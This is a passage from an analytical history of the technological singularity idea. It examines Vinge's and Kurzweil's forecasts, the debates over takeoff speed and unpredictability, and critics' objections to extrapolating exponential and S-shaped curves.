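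The other reason was again the rise of humankind. Early humans could change their surroundings far faster than other animals, and something similarly far beyond people might outpace them in the same way. Squeezing a century of human progress into 100 hours would take a speed-up of about 8,800 times, which is compatible with Vinge's estimate that people solve many problems "thousands of times faster" than natural selection. However, there is no particular reason to expect the next gap to be as large as the last one, and early humans took many thousands of years to spread around the world. The analogy makes it plausible that change would be fast by human standards, but it is much weaker support for a figure in hours.

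Vinge told Orban that most of his friends who discussed the singularity thought a hundred-hour takeoff terribly unlikely, and that he was only saying it was imaginable. He also hoped it wouldn't happen. It would be like an avalanche, with no time for planning. The worst version in his 2003 notes was an arms race between two countries, in which the equivalent of decades of spying took place in the last few hours and people gave up all control to machines with destructive goals.

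A soft takeoff would leave room for planning and experiment. In the 2005 talk, Vinge favoured intelligence amplification partly for this reason, since it might let researchers keep up as events sped up. He also reported a friend's objection, which he thought valid, that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" from evolution and that a machine designed from scratch might be less inclined to violence than an amplified human.

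### How a future without a singularity would look

Vinge didn't think a singularity was certain, and he tried to describe what people would see if it wasn't coming. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) urged his audience to prepare several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. He also warned, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated," although his own predicted dates for the singularity relied heavily on one.

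In the 1993 essay, Vinge's warning sign was a leveling off in hardware performance. Researchers at an August 1992 workshop had disagreed about how far computers were behind the human brain. A minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of 1,000. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, which could put computers behind by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing these gaps would take until about 2007 or about 2042, respectively. Vinge added that in the second case the doubling might not continue. Engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Progress would then end in what looked like a golden age.

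By 2003 he had come to think that software was the stronger objection. People might build hardware as powerful as a brain and never manage to organise it into a mind. He summed this up in a half-joking rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.) Under this rule, the best possible software S improves only with the logarithm of the hardware H:

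S = c log H

where c is a constant. Each doubling of H then adds the same fixed amount to S. A machine with a million times the power of some starting point would run software only twice as effective as a machine with a thousand times that power. Exponential progress in hardware would produce steady, linear progress in software.

The rule alone doesn't prevent a runaway. Suppose the software also designs the hardware, which improves at a percentage rate proportional to S. Then H grows at a rate proportional to H log H, which speeds up forever without ever becoming infinite, and S grows exponentially. For progress to stall, designing hardware must also become harder as hardware advances. Vinge seems to have had this in mind, because one of the symptoms he listed was software too weak to support radical research on hardware.

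The 2005 talk lists two other symptoms, which are that large software projects fail and that demand for hardware doesn't keep up with Moore's law. In the long run, people would depend on layers of software built up over thousands of years. The Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk he gave there describes a world whose heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools. War or some natural catastrophe might also prevent a singularity, for reasons unrelated to software.

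He also named signs in the other direction. In 1993 he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work until true technological unemployment appeared. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace ever sooner, though he admitted that his own impression of this might only mean he was getting old. Unemployment is the more useful sign because governments measure it, but the figures alone can't show whether machines are the cause. In 2003 he suggested watching progress in large software projects and in applying biological ideas to huge networks of parallel processors.

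The second of these was a good choice. The leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain, and companies train them on vast numbers of chips at once. Most of the signs of failure have not appeared. The speed of individual processors stalled in the mid-2000s, about when Vinge said a levelling off might begin, but engineers kept total computing power rising by using more processors together. In 2010 Vinge judged that hardware was still on track. Large software projects still fail fairly often, as they did in 1993, so their failures don't help much in telling which of the two futures is more likely.

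### The forecast window in December 2026

In 1993 Vinge predicted, largely from the trend in hardware, that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To give his prediction fixed dates, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. This range is similar to the majority view at the 1992 workshop, that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032.

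Vinge kept to his original date range for the singularity for the rest of his career, and in 2003 he called it reasonable. According to Brand, in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Vinge said in 2007 that a singularity within the next few decades was still the most likely outcome, and in 2010 he repeated the original dates. He usually added the condition that no catastrophe came first.

The table sets out his main claims, what would count against each, and how each stands.

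| Claim | What would count against it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No superhuman intelligence before 2005 | A clear case before that date | Correct |
| Superhuman intelligence within thirty years of 1993 | None by March 2023 | Wrong by his 2007 definition |
| Superhuman intelligence by 2030 | None by the end of that year | Open, with four years left |
| Superhuman machines soon after human-level ones | A long pause at the human level | Hard to judge |
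| A hard takeoff is possible | Proof that some step must take longer | Open |
| Unaided people could not understand the world afterwards | People who follow a full explanation of it | Untestable so far |

The first row deserves some credit, because Good had expected his machine within the twentieth century. The fourth row is hard to judge because AI systems far outperform people at some intellectual tasks and do worse at others that most people find easy. There may never be a date on which machines are simply at the human level.

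The same unevenness makes the 2030 deadline less clear than it looks. No AI system in December 2026 surpasses people in every intellectual and creative dimension, so the singularity hasn't happened by Vinge's 2007 definition. But a system could transform science and still be worse than a ten-year-old at reading a cluttered picture. If AI is still that uneven at the end of 2030, Vinge's forecast will have failed by his definition, even though progress may by then be as fast as he expected.

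## Several claims under one word, 1998–2010

Vinge's 1993 essay combined claims about superhuman minds, the speed of progress and the limits of foresight. Readers could accept some and reject others, so people arguing about "the singularity" often meant different things. From 1998 on, several writers tried to separate the claims.

The fullest attempt was a debate organised by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and that 13 did, including the novelist David Brin. I. J. Good and Cosma Shalizi were also invited but sent no comments. Vinge answered each of the 13. An open discussion followed for two weeks in September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

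### Bostrom's three claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people used the word for at least three different things. His comment, which a 2013 book reprints alongside Brin's, names them:

- Verticality: a time at which technology develops extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: a time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

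Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom couldn't tell which of them belonged to the definition. If a superhuman machine arrived and technology advanced very quickly, but people could still foresee much of what came next, it was unclear whether that would be a singularity that Vinge had described wrongly or no singularity at all. Bostrom admitted that this was purely a question about words, but thought people would misunderstand one another until they settled it.

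Vinge replied by reducing his idea to two points. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called verticality only a plausible side effect. Vinge thus made superintelligence the core of the idea, kept a milder form of unpredictability, and left speed out of the definition.

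In the mailing-list discussion, a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge ranked the outcomes he would bet on, though he called the exercise foolish. He put a very hard takeoff first. His second choice was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Hanson, who had hoped Vinge would defend a specific forecast, gave up at this point ("O.K. Uncle") and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

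### Whether improvements get harder

Hanson's own comment criticised the reasoning behind verticality. He asked readers to imagine an engineer repeatedly making itself 1 per cent smarter, where extra intelligence shortens the time any mental task takes. If the task never gets harder, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time.

The outcome depends heavily on that "if", and nobody had measured how much harder each improvement would be than the last. Suppose the first improvement takes a month. If every later one is equally hard, each takes slightly less time than the one before, and the engineer's intelligence grows without limit within 101 months, or about eight and a half years. If each improvement is 1 per cent harder than the last, the added difficulty exactly cancels the added speed, so every step takes a month and the engineer is about 2.7 times as intelligent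 after 101 months as at the start. If each is 2 per cent harder, the steps get longer, progress follows nearly a straight line, and the engineer is only about twice as intelligent after the same period.

Hanson thought improvements normally get harder, because people make the easy ones first. Students learn how to learn, but the value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more slowly the longer they do a job. Average IQ scores rose throughout the twentieth century without speeding up. Computers made chip engineers effectively smarter, but Moore's law didn't accelerate, because their design problems got harder too.

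These are good examples of a common pattern, but in none of them does anyone redesign their own brain. Schooling, for instance, adds knowledge to a brain without changing its design. A machine that could rewrite its own software might or might not find a long run of easy improvements that people have never been able to try.

Hal Finney, a programmer, suggested on the list that computers might eventually supply millions or billions of times as much thinking power as all of humanity. Hanson answered that if computing power kept growing at its usual rate and came to dominate the economy, output might double every two years or so. That is much faster than the 15 years he gives for the industrial era and would be a singularity in the growth sense, but it is still much slower than a transformation within days.

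Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow, since people already have human-level intelligence and haven't yet used it to make themselves fundamentally smarter. (Engineers can copy and edit software, though, which they can't do with a brain.) According to Vinge, most people he had spoken to found human-level machines harder to believe in than the step from there to superintelligence.

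More also expected the rest of the world to slow a superintelligence down. It would need money, experimental results, and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before clear gains in productivity appeared. He concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." This prediction is easier to test than Vinge's two points, because it would be wrong if the first superintelligence transformed the world within weeks.

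### If nothing could be known

Vinge observed that the most common criticism in this exchange was of his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

Bostrom argued that the claim would undermine any attempt to prepare. If nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, then nobody can know whether building the first superintelligence carefully would lead to a better world than building it carelessly, and nobody has a reason to prefer either approach. Vinge plainly didn't accept that conclusion, since he wrote that if takeoff was soft, speculating about what superhumans might be like was "a matter of life and death".

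This shows that nobody can consistently hold the strong claim and also recommend a way to prepare. The claim could still be true, however unwelcome. Advising people who like the present world to avoid a leap into the unknown still requires predicting that the unknown world would probably be worse.

Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, makes the related point that total ignorance about superintelligence is a philosophical thesis and needs an argument. The usual argument, given in LessWrong's *event horizon thesis*, is that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, which no human is. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents a version of this argument as a formal proof.

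The argument works against exact forecasts of what a superintelligence will do. A weak chess player can't reliably predict a much stronger program's next move, or she would play as well as the program. But she can be almost certain that it will beat her. Yampolskiy makes the same observation about the developers of chess and Go programs, and allows that people may still predict moves better than chance. So greater intelligence can make a machine's results more predictable even as its actions become less so, if the observer knows the machine's goal.

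Bostrom's own predictions depend on that proviso. He thought a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that people could use economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences. He also thought a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it, so people could forecast the far future by working out who the makers would be and what they would want. This forecast assumes that the makers avoid any serious mistake that could give the superintelligence other values, such as a wish to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible.

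The physicist Michael Nielsen divided Vinge's picture into three hypotheses of his own:

- Dominant AI: within a few decades, AI will dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered.
- Incomprehensibility: if that happens, people can make no predictions about what follows.
- Defeatism: new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict.

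Nielsen doubted the dominance hypothesis because very intelligent beings may not want to rule ("Feynman never ran for President"). People and bacteria can each be said to dominate the Earth, and they mostly don't compete for the same things. On incomprehensibility, he pointed out that a prediction need only identify some futures as more probable than others to be useful. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but the evidence strongly suggested that he would.

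Nielsen argued against defeatism, saying that people can still discover limits that would bind even a superintelligence. In 1982, for example, physicists noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. The proof used only facts known since the 1920s. This argument is a good answer to people who give up on prediction altogether, but it has little bearing on unpredictability as Bostrom defined it, because his definition already makes an exception for physics. Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

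### Prediction and understanding

An event is hard to predict if better data or more thought would improve the forecast, as with an election. It is impossible to predict if neither would help, as with the exact moment when a radioactive atom decays. It is impossible to understand if even a full explanation afterwards would not help. The blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity" (2004)* gives the example of poetry, which nobody could have explained to human ancestors who had no language.

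People can understand things they can't predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences at the start grow until they ruin any detailed forecast, even when the equations are well known. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that chaos would limit a superintelligence's forecasts too. It also notes that the statistics of simple chaotic systems can be predictable when particular outcomes are not. Similarly, a forecaster may know roughly how warm next July will be without knowing whether it will rain on the ninth.

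One can also predict behaviour without understanding it. Finney pointed out that butterflies understand nothing about people but avoid them as large animals, and that lice, ants and cockroaches have thrived around people. People might likewise make crude predictions about superhuman behaviour while missing nearly all of the thought behind it. This is only mildly reassuring, because an insect's instincts can fail when people make something new, such as an electric lamp.

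Whether people could understand superhuman minds depends on how general human thinking is. Hanson, one of the critics who rejected Vinge's comparison with goldfish, argued that even a very stupid computer can follow almost anything if someone spells it out in enough detail. He added that groups already understand things that no single member does. The commentator Damien Sullivan said that a superhuman mind would differ from a human one as a computer with a large memory differs from one with a small memory, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch.

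But a person can follow every step of a computation without understanding it. A clerk with enough paper could carry out a chess program's calculations by hand and have no idea why it wins. If the program were large, the clerk would also not live long enough to work out its first move. People's ability to grasp something given unlimited time is therefore a poor guide to whether they would grasp it in practice.

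Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to find a more moderate view plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person and draws on extraordinarily good intuition. People might then talk with such a mind in the ordinary way but not see where its best ideas came from.

His milder wording was "qualitatively less understandable", which Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found hard to object to. The best defence of it is that nearly every forecast about society takes human nature for granted. Someone in 1800 who heard about railways could have reasoned that people would use them to trade, visit relatives and move armies, because people had always wanted to do those things. If superhuman minds were in charge, a forecaster would have to work out what they wanted, and could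 no longer do so by introspection. The future would then be less understandable than it was before the steam engine, though forecasters could still understand some of it.

The milder claim is vague, but researchers could test part of it by comparing the accuracy of ten-year forecasts made before and after the first clearly superhuman system. If the later forecasts were just as accurate, the future would not have become less predictable. Understanding would need a separate test, such as whether experts could follow explanations of new discoveries.

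### Three schools and nine meanings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of AI, took part in the 1998 exchange as an enthusiast. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target date, not a prediction. Yudkowsky (2007) later sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools and gave each a core claim and a stronger one. The proponents listed in the table come from LessWrong's summary.

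| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Proponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say roughly when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, inventor |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, with very strange results | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict what follows | Vernor Vinge |
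| Intelligence explosion | An intelligence that makes itself smarter gets better at making itself smarter | This loop produces a huge leap in ability very quickly | I. J. Good |

Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend a smooth curve of computing progress well past the first superhuman machine to describe life at the end of the century. The event horizon school holds that nobody can make that forecast, while the intelligence explosion school holds that the curve is wrong because progress would depart from the earlier trend once machines were doing the research.

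Alexander Chislenko also criticized the smooth curves in 1998. He observed that people had become excited in turn about the growth of population, energy use, space travel and computing, and suggested that a trend attracts the most attention just before it peaks. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

Sandberg made a finer division, into nine meanings.

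| Meaning | What happens | One proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Ray Kurzweil |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates a mind smarter than any human | Singularity Institute |
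| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vernor Vinge |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, as when separate cells became animals | Valentin Turchin |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis | Didier Sornette |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow | Theodore Modis |
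| Infinite progress | Progress becomes infinite within a finite time | Few or none; perhaps Frank Tipler |

Sandberg found that most usage falls into three groups, which match Yudkowsky's schools. But some of the remaining meanings are very different. An inflexion point is nearly the opposite of accelerating change, as his equation for the growth of knowledge X shows:

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

Here r is a constant and K is the most that anyone could ever know. While X is small, it grows almost exponentially. Yearly progress peaks when X reaches half of K and then declines. Someone who used the word in this sense would announce the singularity just as progress began to slow.

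### How the claims come apart

Sandberg describes a model in which superintelligence arrives without acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate. Suppose nearly all people score between 95 and 105, and machines start at zero and gain one point a year. The machines would score below nearly everyone for 95 years, then overtake nearly everyone in the next ten. Observers who notice only differences near the human level would report a sudden leap, even though the rate of improvement never changed.

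Explosive growth doesn't require superintelligence either. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg summarises, more people produce more inventions, and more inventions feed more people. Technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to the population L. Because income stays at subsistence level, population expands whenever technology allows it to, so its own percentage growth rate is also proportional to L. This gives

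dL/dt = cL²

where c is a constant. The growth is hyperbolic, and L becomes infinite at a definite date, although nobody in the model is any smarter than their ancestors.

Bostrom raised a similar case in 1998. He thought nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, might bring very fast progress without superintelligence. He wouldn't have called that a singularity, because designing complicated products would still be hard and the change would take several years. Vinge agreed, but someone who uses the word in the growth sense could reasonably call such progress a singularity.

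The future can be unpredictable without accelerating technology or a superior mind. Detailed weather forecasts, for example, stop being useful after about two weeks. Chislenko thought that most people already found the future of civilisation unpredictable, so for them the singularity had arrived. How far ahead the future can be predicted depends on who is predicting, so a singularity in this sense may not arrive on the same date for everyone.

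### Ambiguity and contradiction

These cases show that the word is ambiguous, which is a lesser fault than incoherence. Each of Bostrom's three claims makes sense by itself, and someone can hold all three without contradiction if the unpredictability is only partial.

Problems arise when people treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. A chart of rising computer speeds supports accelerating change but is much weaker evidence for superintelligence. As Chislenko put it, a model of an insect's intelligence with a million times more memory and speed would give us only a lot of very fast insects.

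A writer who means all three claims at once also has more to prove. If each had a 60 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all three were true would be 22 per cent. They probably aren't independent, since superintelligence would make rapid progress more likely, so the chance would be higher, though still no more than 60 per cent.

### Proposals to replace the word

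Peter McCluskey, another of the 1998 commentators, thought the mathematical associations of "singularity" encouraged apocalyptic thinking. He proposed "the transcendence" or "the transcension" instead. Vinge conceded that the greatest weakness of his term was that it suggested something infinite, which he had never meant. He liked "the transcendence" but worried that it sounded religious. Chislenko preferred "Concept Horizon", and the writer Damien Broderick had already published a book called *The Spike*.

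The complaint came up again in *We need a better word than "Singularity"*. The blogger, who had published a hypertext edition of one of Vinge's novels, argued that the word was wrong for people who knew the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. Readers suggested "tipping point" and "technological phase change", Broderick repeated his case for "the Spike", and Yudkowsky proposed "International Talk Like a Pirate Day". An advantage of "technological phase change" is that the change need not happen everywhere at once, just as ice can melt in one place while staying frozen in another.

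One reader, Brian Atkins, defended the original word. He said that if takeoff was hard, people could look back and identify the few days when everything changed, and "singularity" would fit quite well. No replacement caught on, perhaps because each name also suits one claim and misleads about the others: "spike" suggests speed, "transcendence" suggests greater minds, and "horizon" suggests a limit to foresight. "Horizon" is itself ambiguous, since Sandberg uses "event horizon" in *A somewhat delayed annual review* for the point after which people can no longer steer away from an outcome, even if they can see it coming.

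Some critics, according to Sandberg, wanted to avoid the word altogether. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) largely did so because readers associated it with claims the two did not want to defend. They argued for an "intelligence explosion" instead. Bostrom also avoided the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and used more precise terms. The philosopher David Chalmers kept it but used it only for an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. This narrower meaning excludes accelerating change and unpredictability, leaving a specific claim about machines that people can debate.

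## Kurzweil's dated forecasts and their critics, 2001–2025

Chalmers left accelerating change out of his definition, but the best-known forecasts of a singularity are based on it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended curves of technological progress to predict that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. His critics have mostly objected to how he derived the dates from the curves.

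### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technological progress speeds up because people use the best tools of one generation to build the next, as engineers use computers to design better computers. Improving technologies also attract more money, which speeds up progress further. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, rises fast and then levels off. Kurzweil held that a new method then takes over, so the overall curve keeps rising.

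Kurzweil's main evidence comes from computing. He plotted how much computing power $1,000 could buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The amount kept rising as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

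The essay also contains a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W be knowledge of how to build computers:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Together these give ordinary exponential growth at the rate c₁c₂. Kurzweil then added N, the total spending on computers, which grows exponentially on its own:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂NW

The growth rate of knowledge now rises exponentially too, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth. If knowledge grows at 5 per cent a year at first and spending doubles every decade, the rate is 10 per cent after ten years, 20 per cent after twenty and 40 per cent after thirty. It never becomes infinite. (The solution in the essay, which Sandberg repeats, has t² in the exponent. That is too slow for these equations, but the slip doesn't affect Kurzweil's dates, which come from a separate formula.)

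Sandberg saw no reason for spending to grow independently at a fixed pace when better technology makes the economy richer. If spending (N) rose in proportion to knowledge (W), knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to W² and reach infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil tentatively ruled out growth that fast because he thought infinite information very unlikely. His law therefore doesn't predict a finite-time singularity, and he wrote in his 2001 essay that growth rates stay finite.

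Kurzweil also estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That figure is correct only if each decade's final rate applies to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 15,000 years. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how to measure a "year of progress" across medicine, transport and computing, so no observation in 2100 could confirm either number.

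### From computer prices to 2029 and 2045

To get dates, Kurzweil fitted a formula to the data on computers:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

He then estimated that a human brain performs about 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on about 100 billion neurons, about 1,000 connections per neuron, and about 200 calculations per second per connection. According to the formula, $1,000 buys that much computing power in about 2023, and as much as that of ten billion brains in about 2049. A large error in the brain estimate would not move these dates much, because at the 2001 pace a hundredfold increase in computing power per dollar took only about six years.

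Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone wouldn't make a machine intelligent. He thought the most promising source of software was the brain, which researchers would scan in fine detail and then copy. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected good models of the brain by the mid-2020s and, by 2029, a computer that would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In *So what is the singularity?* (2005), he likewise said that machines would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence "within a quarter century". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a later, stronger claim from him, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

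The date of 2045 has a different basis. Kurzweil chose it as the year when machine intelligence would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. But nothing in the mathematics picks out a billion. Suppose the world has a trillion dollars to spend on computers. His 2001 formula then gives these dates:

| Computing power that $1 trillion buys | Year |
|---|---|
| Equal to all human brains | 2027 |
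| A thousand times as much | 2035 |
| A million times as much | 2042 |
| A billion times as much | 2049 |

The revised figures in the 2005 book moved the last of these to 2045. Anyone who thought a thousandfold advantage was enough to transform civilisation could have used the same curve to predict a singularity a decade earlier.

Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The subtitle changed from *When Humans Transcend Biology* to *When We Merge with AI*, though merging with machines had been part of his forecast since 2001. He deserves some credit for leaving the dates alone for two decades, because a forecast can't be proved wrong if its deadline keeps moving.

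### An exponential curve has no knee

In 2001 Kurzweil described the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". In a 2005 book he wrote that growth turns explosive beyond the "knee" of the curve. A blog post from the same month, *singularity is near* (2005), objected that exponential curves don't have knees, since the apparent bend depends on how tall the graph is.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 in 1985 and doubles every two years. Someone draws three graphs of it, each just tall enough to fit the last value it shows, and marks the knee of each curve where it reaches a tenth of the graph's height.

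| Last year on the graph | Value in that year | Year of the apparent knee |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1,024 | 1998 |
| 2025 | About 1 million | 2018 |
| 2045 | About 1 billion | 2038 |

The quantity grows by 41 per cent a year throughout, and the knee always comes between six and seven years before the right-hand edge. If the third graph is 10 centimetres tall, the value for 2025 is only a tenth of a millimetre above the bottom, so growth that looks explosive on the second graph looks flat on the third.

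The technology writer Kevin Kelly concluded in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that people at any date could have thought a singularity was imminent. Anyone who looks back along an exponential curve sees a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb to the present.

This objection applies strictly to simple exponential growth. In Kurzweil's double exponential, the doubling time gets shorter, and redrawing the graph doesn't change that. But it shortens very gradually, from about 14 months in 2000 to about 8 months in 2045 by his formula, and no year in between stands out.

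In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but argued that its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network again grew eightfold, from 10 million to 80 million, and this time the growth changed how the world worked.

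That is a good reply to Kelly, but it means that to date the singularity, a forecaster has to know what level of a technology is transformative as well as when the curve will reach it. An engineer in the 1980s could have predicted the size of the network in the 1990s fairly well, but would still have had to guess how many connected computers it would take to change the way people shop. Kurzweil also agreed with Kelly that the singularity "is not a discrete event", so 2045 is probably best read as a rough label for a period of rapid change.

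### Milestones that crowd towards the present

Kurzweil's other famous chart shows major events, from the origin of life to the computer, occurring at ever shorter intervals. Much of the data came from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who later became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he gathered 302 milestones from 15 timelines by different authors and looked for clusters of dates, which gave him 28 main events. The first is the big bang, the 25th includes the steam engine, and the last includes both the internet and the human genome. Modis admits that the data are weak, because he supplied the dates for a list that one scholar sent without them, and another timeline consisted of his own guesses.

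Kurzweil's chart uses logarithmic scales for both the age of each event and the gap before the next one, and the points fall close to a straight line. Kelly reproduced a version that the blogger Kevin Drum had extended to the present day, and it seemed to show the singularity happening now. Kurzweil rightly called the extension "utterly invalid". Events 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, for example, would form a perfectly straight line on a chart like this, because the gap after each event is half the event's age. They would converge on whatever date the author chose as the present, so such a chart can't date anything in the future. Kurzweil said that his chart's only purpose was to show that change had accelerated.

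The AI researcher Schmidhuber (2006) found a similar pattern by counting back from 2040 in human lifetimes of 80 years. Agriculture comes 128 lifetimes before that date, writing and the first high civilisations 64, the ancient Greeks 32, printing in China 16, and the first steam engines 4. The gaps keep halving, so history appears to converge around 2040.

Schmidhuber then warned readers to treat the list with skepticism. He was born in 1963 and wanted to live to see the event, which may have biased him towards finding it. He also suggested that people and history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past, perhaps one chapter each to the last 20 years, the 20 before that, the 40 before those, and so on. Important events would then seem to become more frequent towards the present even if their rate had always been constant.

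Modis raised the same doubt after someone told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. Adding more events would reduce random error, but it wouldn't correct the bias if every historian remembers recent times in more detail.

Researchers could test this by collecting timelines from 1800 or 1900 and leaving out everything later. If the acceleration is real, the old timelines should point to roughly the same date as modern ones, but if memory produces it, each should converge on the time its author was writing.

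### S-shaped curves

Modis thought the acceleration was real but would not last. In his view, every natural process that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. The two are almost impossible to tell apart at first. When an S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 per cent higher, but when the S-curve reaches half its ceiling, the exponential is twice as high.

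He used this to estimate how much growth is left after the supposed knee. If the knee is the point where a technology begins to affect society seriously, it falls between 7 and 13 per cent of the ceiling in his examples. The technology would then grow only about 7 to 14 times larger, far too little for a singularity.

Kurzweil had already accepted that individual methods follow S-curves, so the dispute is about what happens when one levels off. Modis replied that a series of S-curves itself forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. One of his main examples of a single S-curve was US oil production. But US output passed its 1970 peak in 2018, after drillers learned to extract oil from shale, which is the kind of new method Kurzweil's argument relies on.

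Modis's other forecasts did no better. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold before it levelled off. Intel's largest processor that year had about 3 billion, and by 2022 a leading AI chip had 80 billion. In 2005 he had put the ceiling for internet use in the United States at 72 per cent of the population. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a historical study of long-term forecasting, Fisher and Severini (2025) put the actual figure at about 92 per cent and rising. The ceiling of an S-curve fitted to early data is often very uncertain.

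Modis also made the milestone data yield a direct test. He defined the change that each milestone brings as inversely proportional to the time before the next, and fitted two curves:

| Next milestones | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential fit predicted a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later, neither of which happened. The S-curve has problems too. Many people would now count the rise of capable AI in the early 2020s as a milestone as large as the internet, about a decade ahead of Modis's date, though he warned that errors could easily exceed 20 years. Because his curve is symmetric, it also puts the end of the universe about 15 billion years away, which suggests that 28 data points were too few to support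 his conclusions.

### Nordmann on extrapolation

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubted that progress had sped up at all. He compared his life with his grandmother's, which ran from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, antibiotics and most vaccines, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent during her life. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen computers and the birth-control pill change the world, but thought much else had changed less than people claimed.

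Two lives are weak evidence about a global trend, and the result depends on what one counts. One reader initially agreed with Nordmann but changed his mind after listing the many inventions since 1957. Still, child mortality is a better measure of human benefit than calculations per second. The comparison shows that a technology can improve exponentially while its effect on people's lives grows much more slowly.

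Nordmann's second argument was against applying computing trends to other fields. A person could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface in 2002, and 40 by 2006. Enthusiasts extended this trend and expected communication as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that users had to concentrate very hard to send each bit, and that progress would require a much better understanding of how thoughts relate to brain activity.

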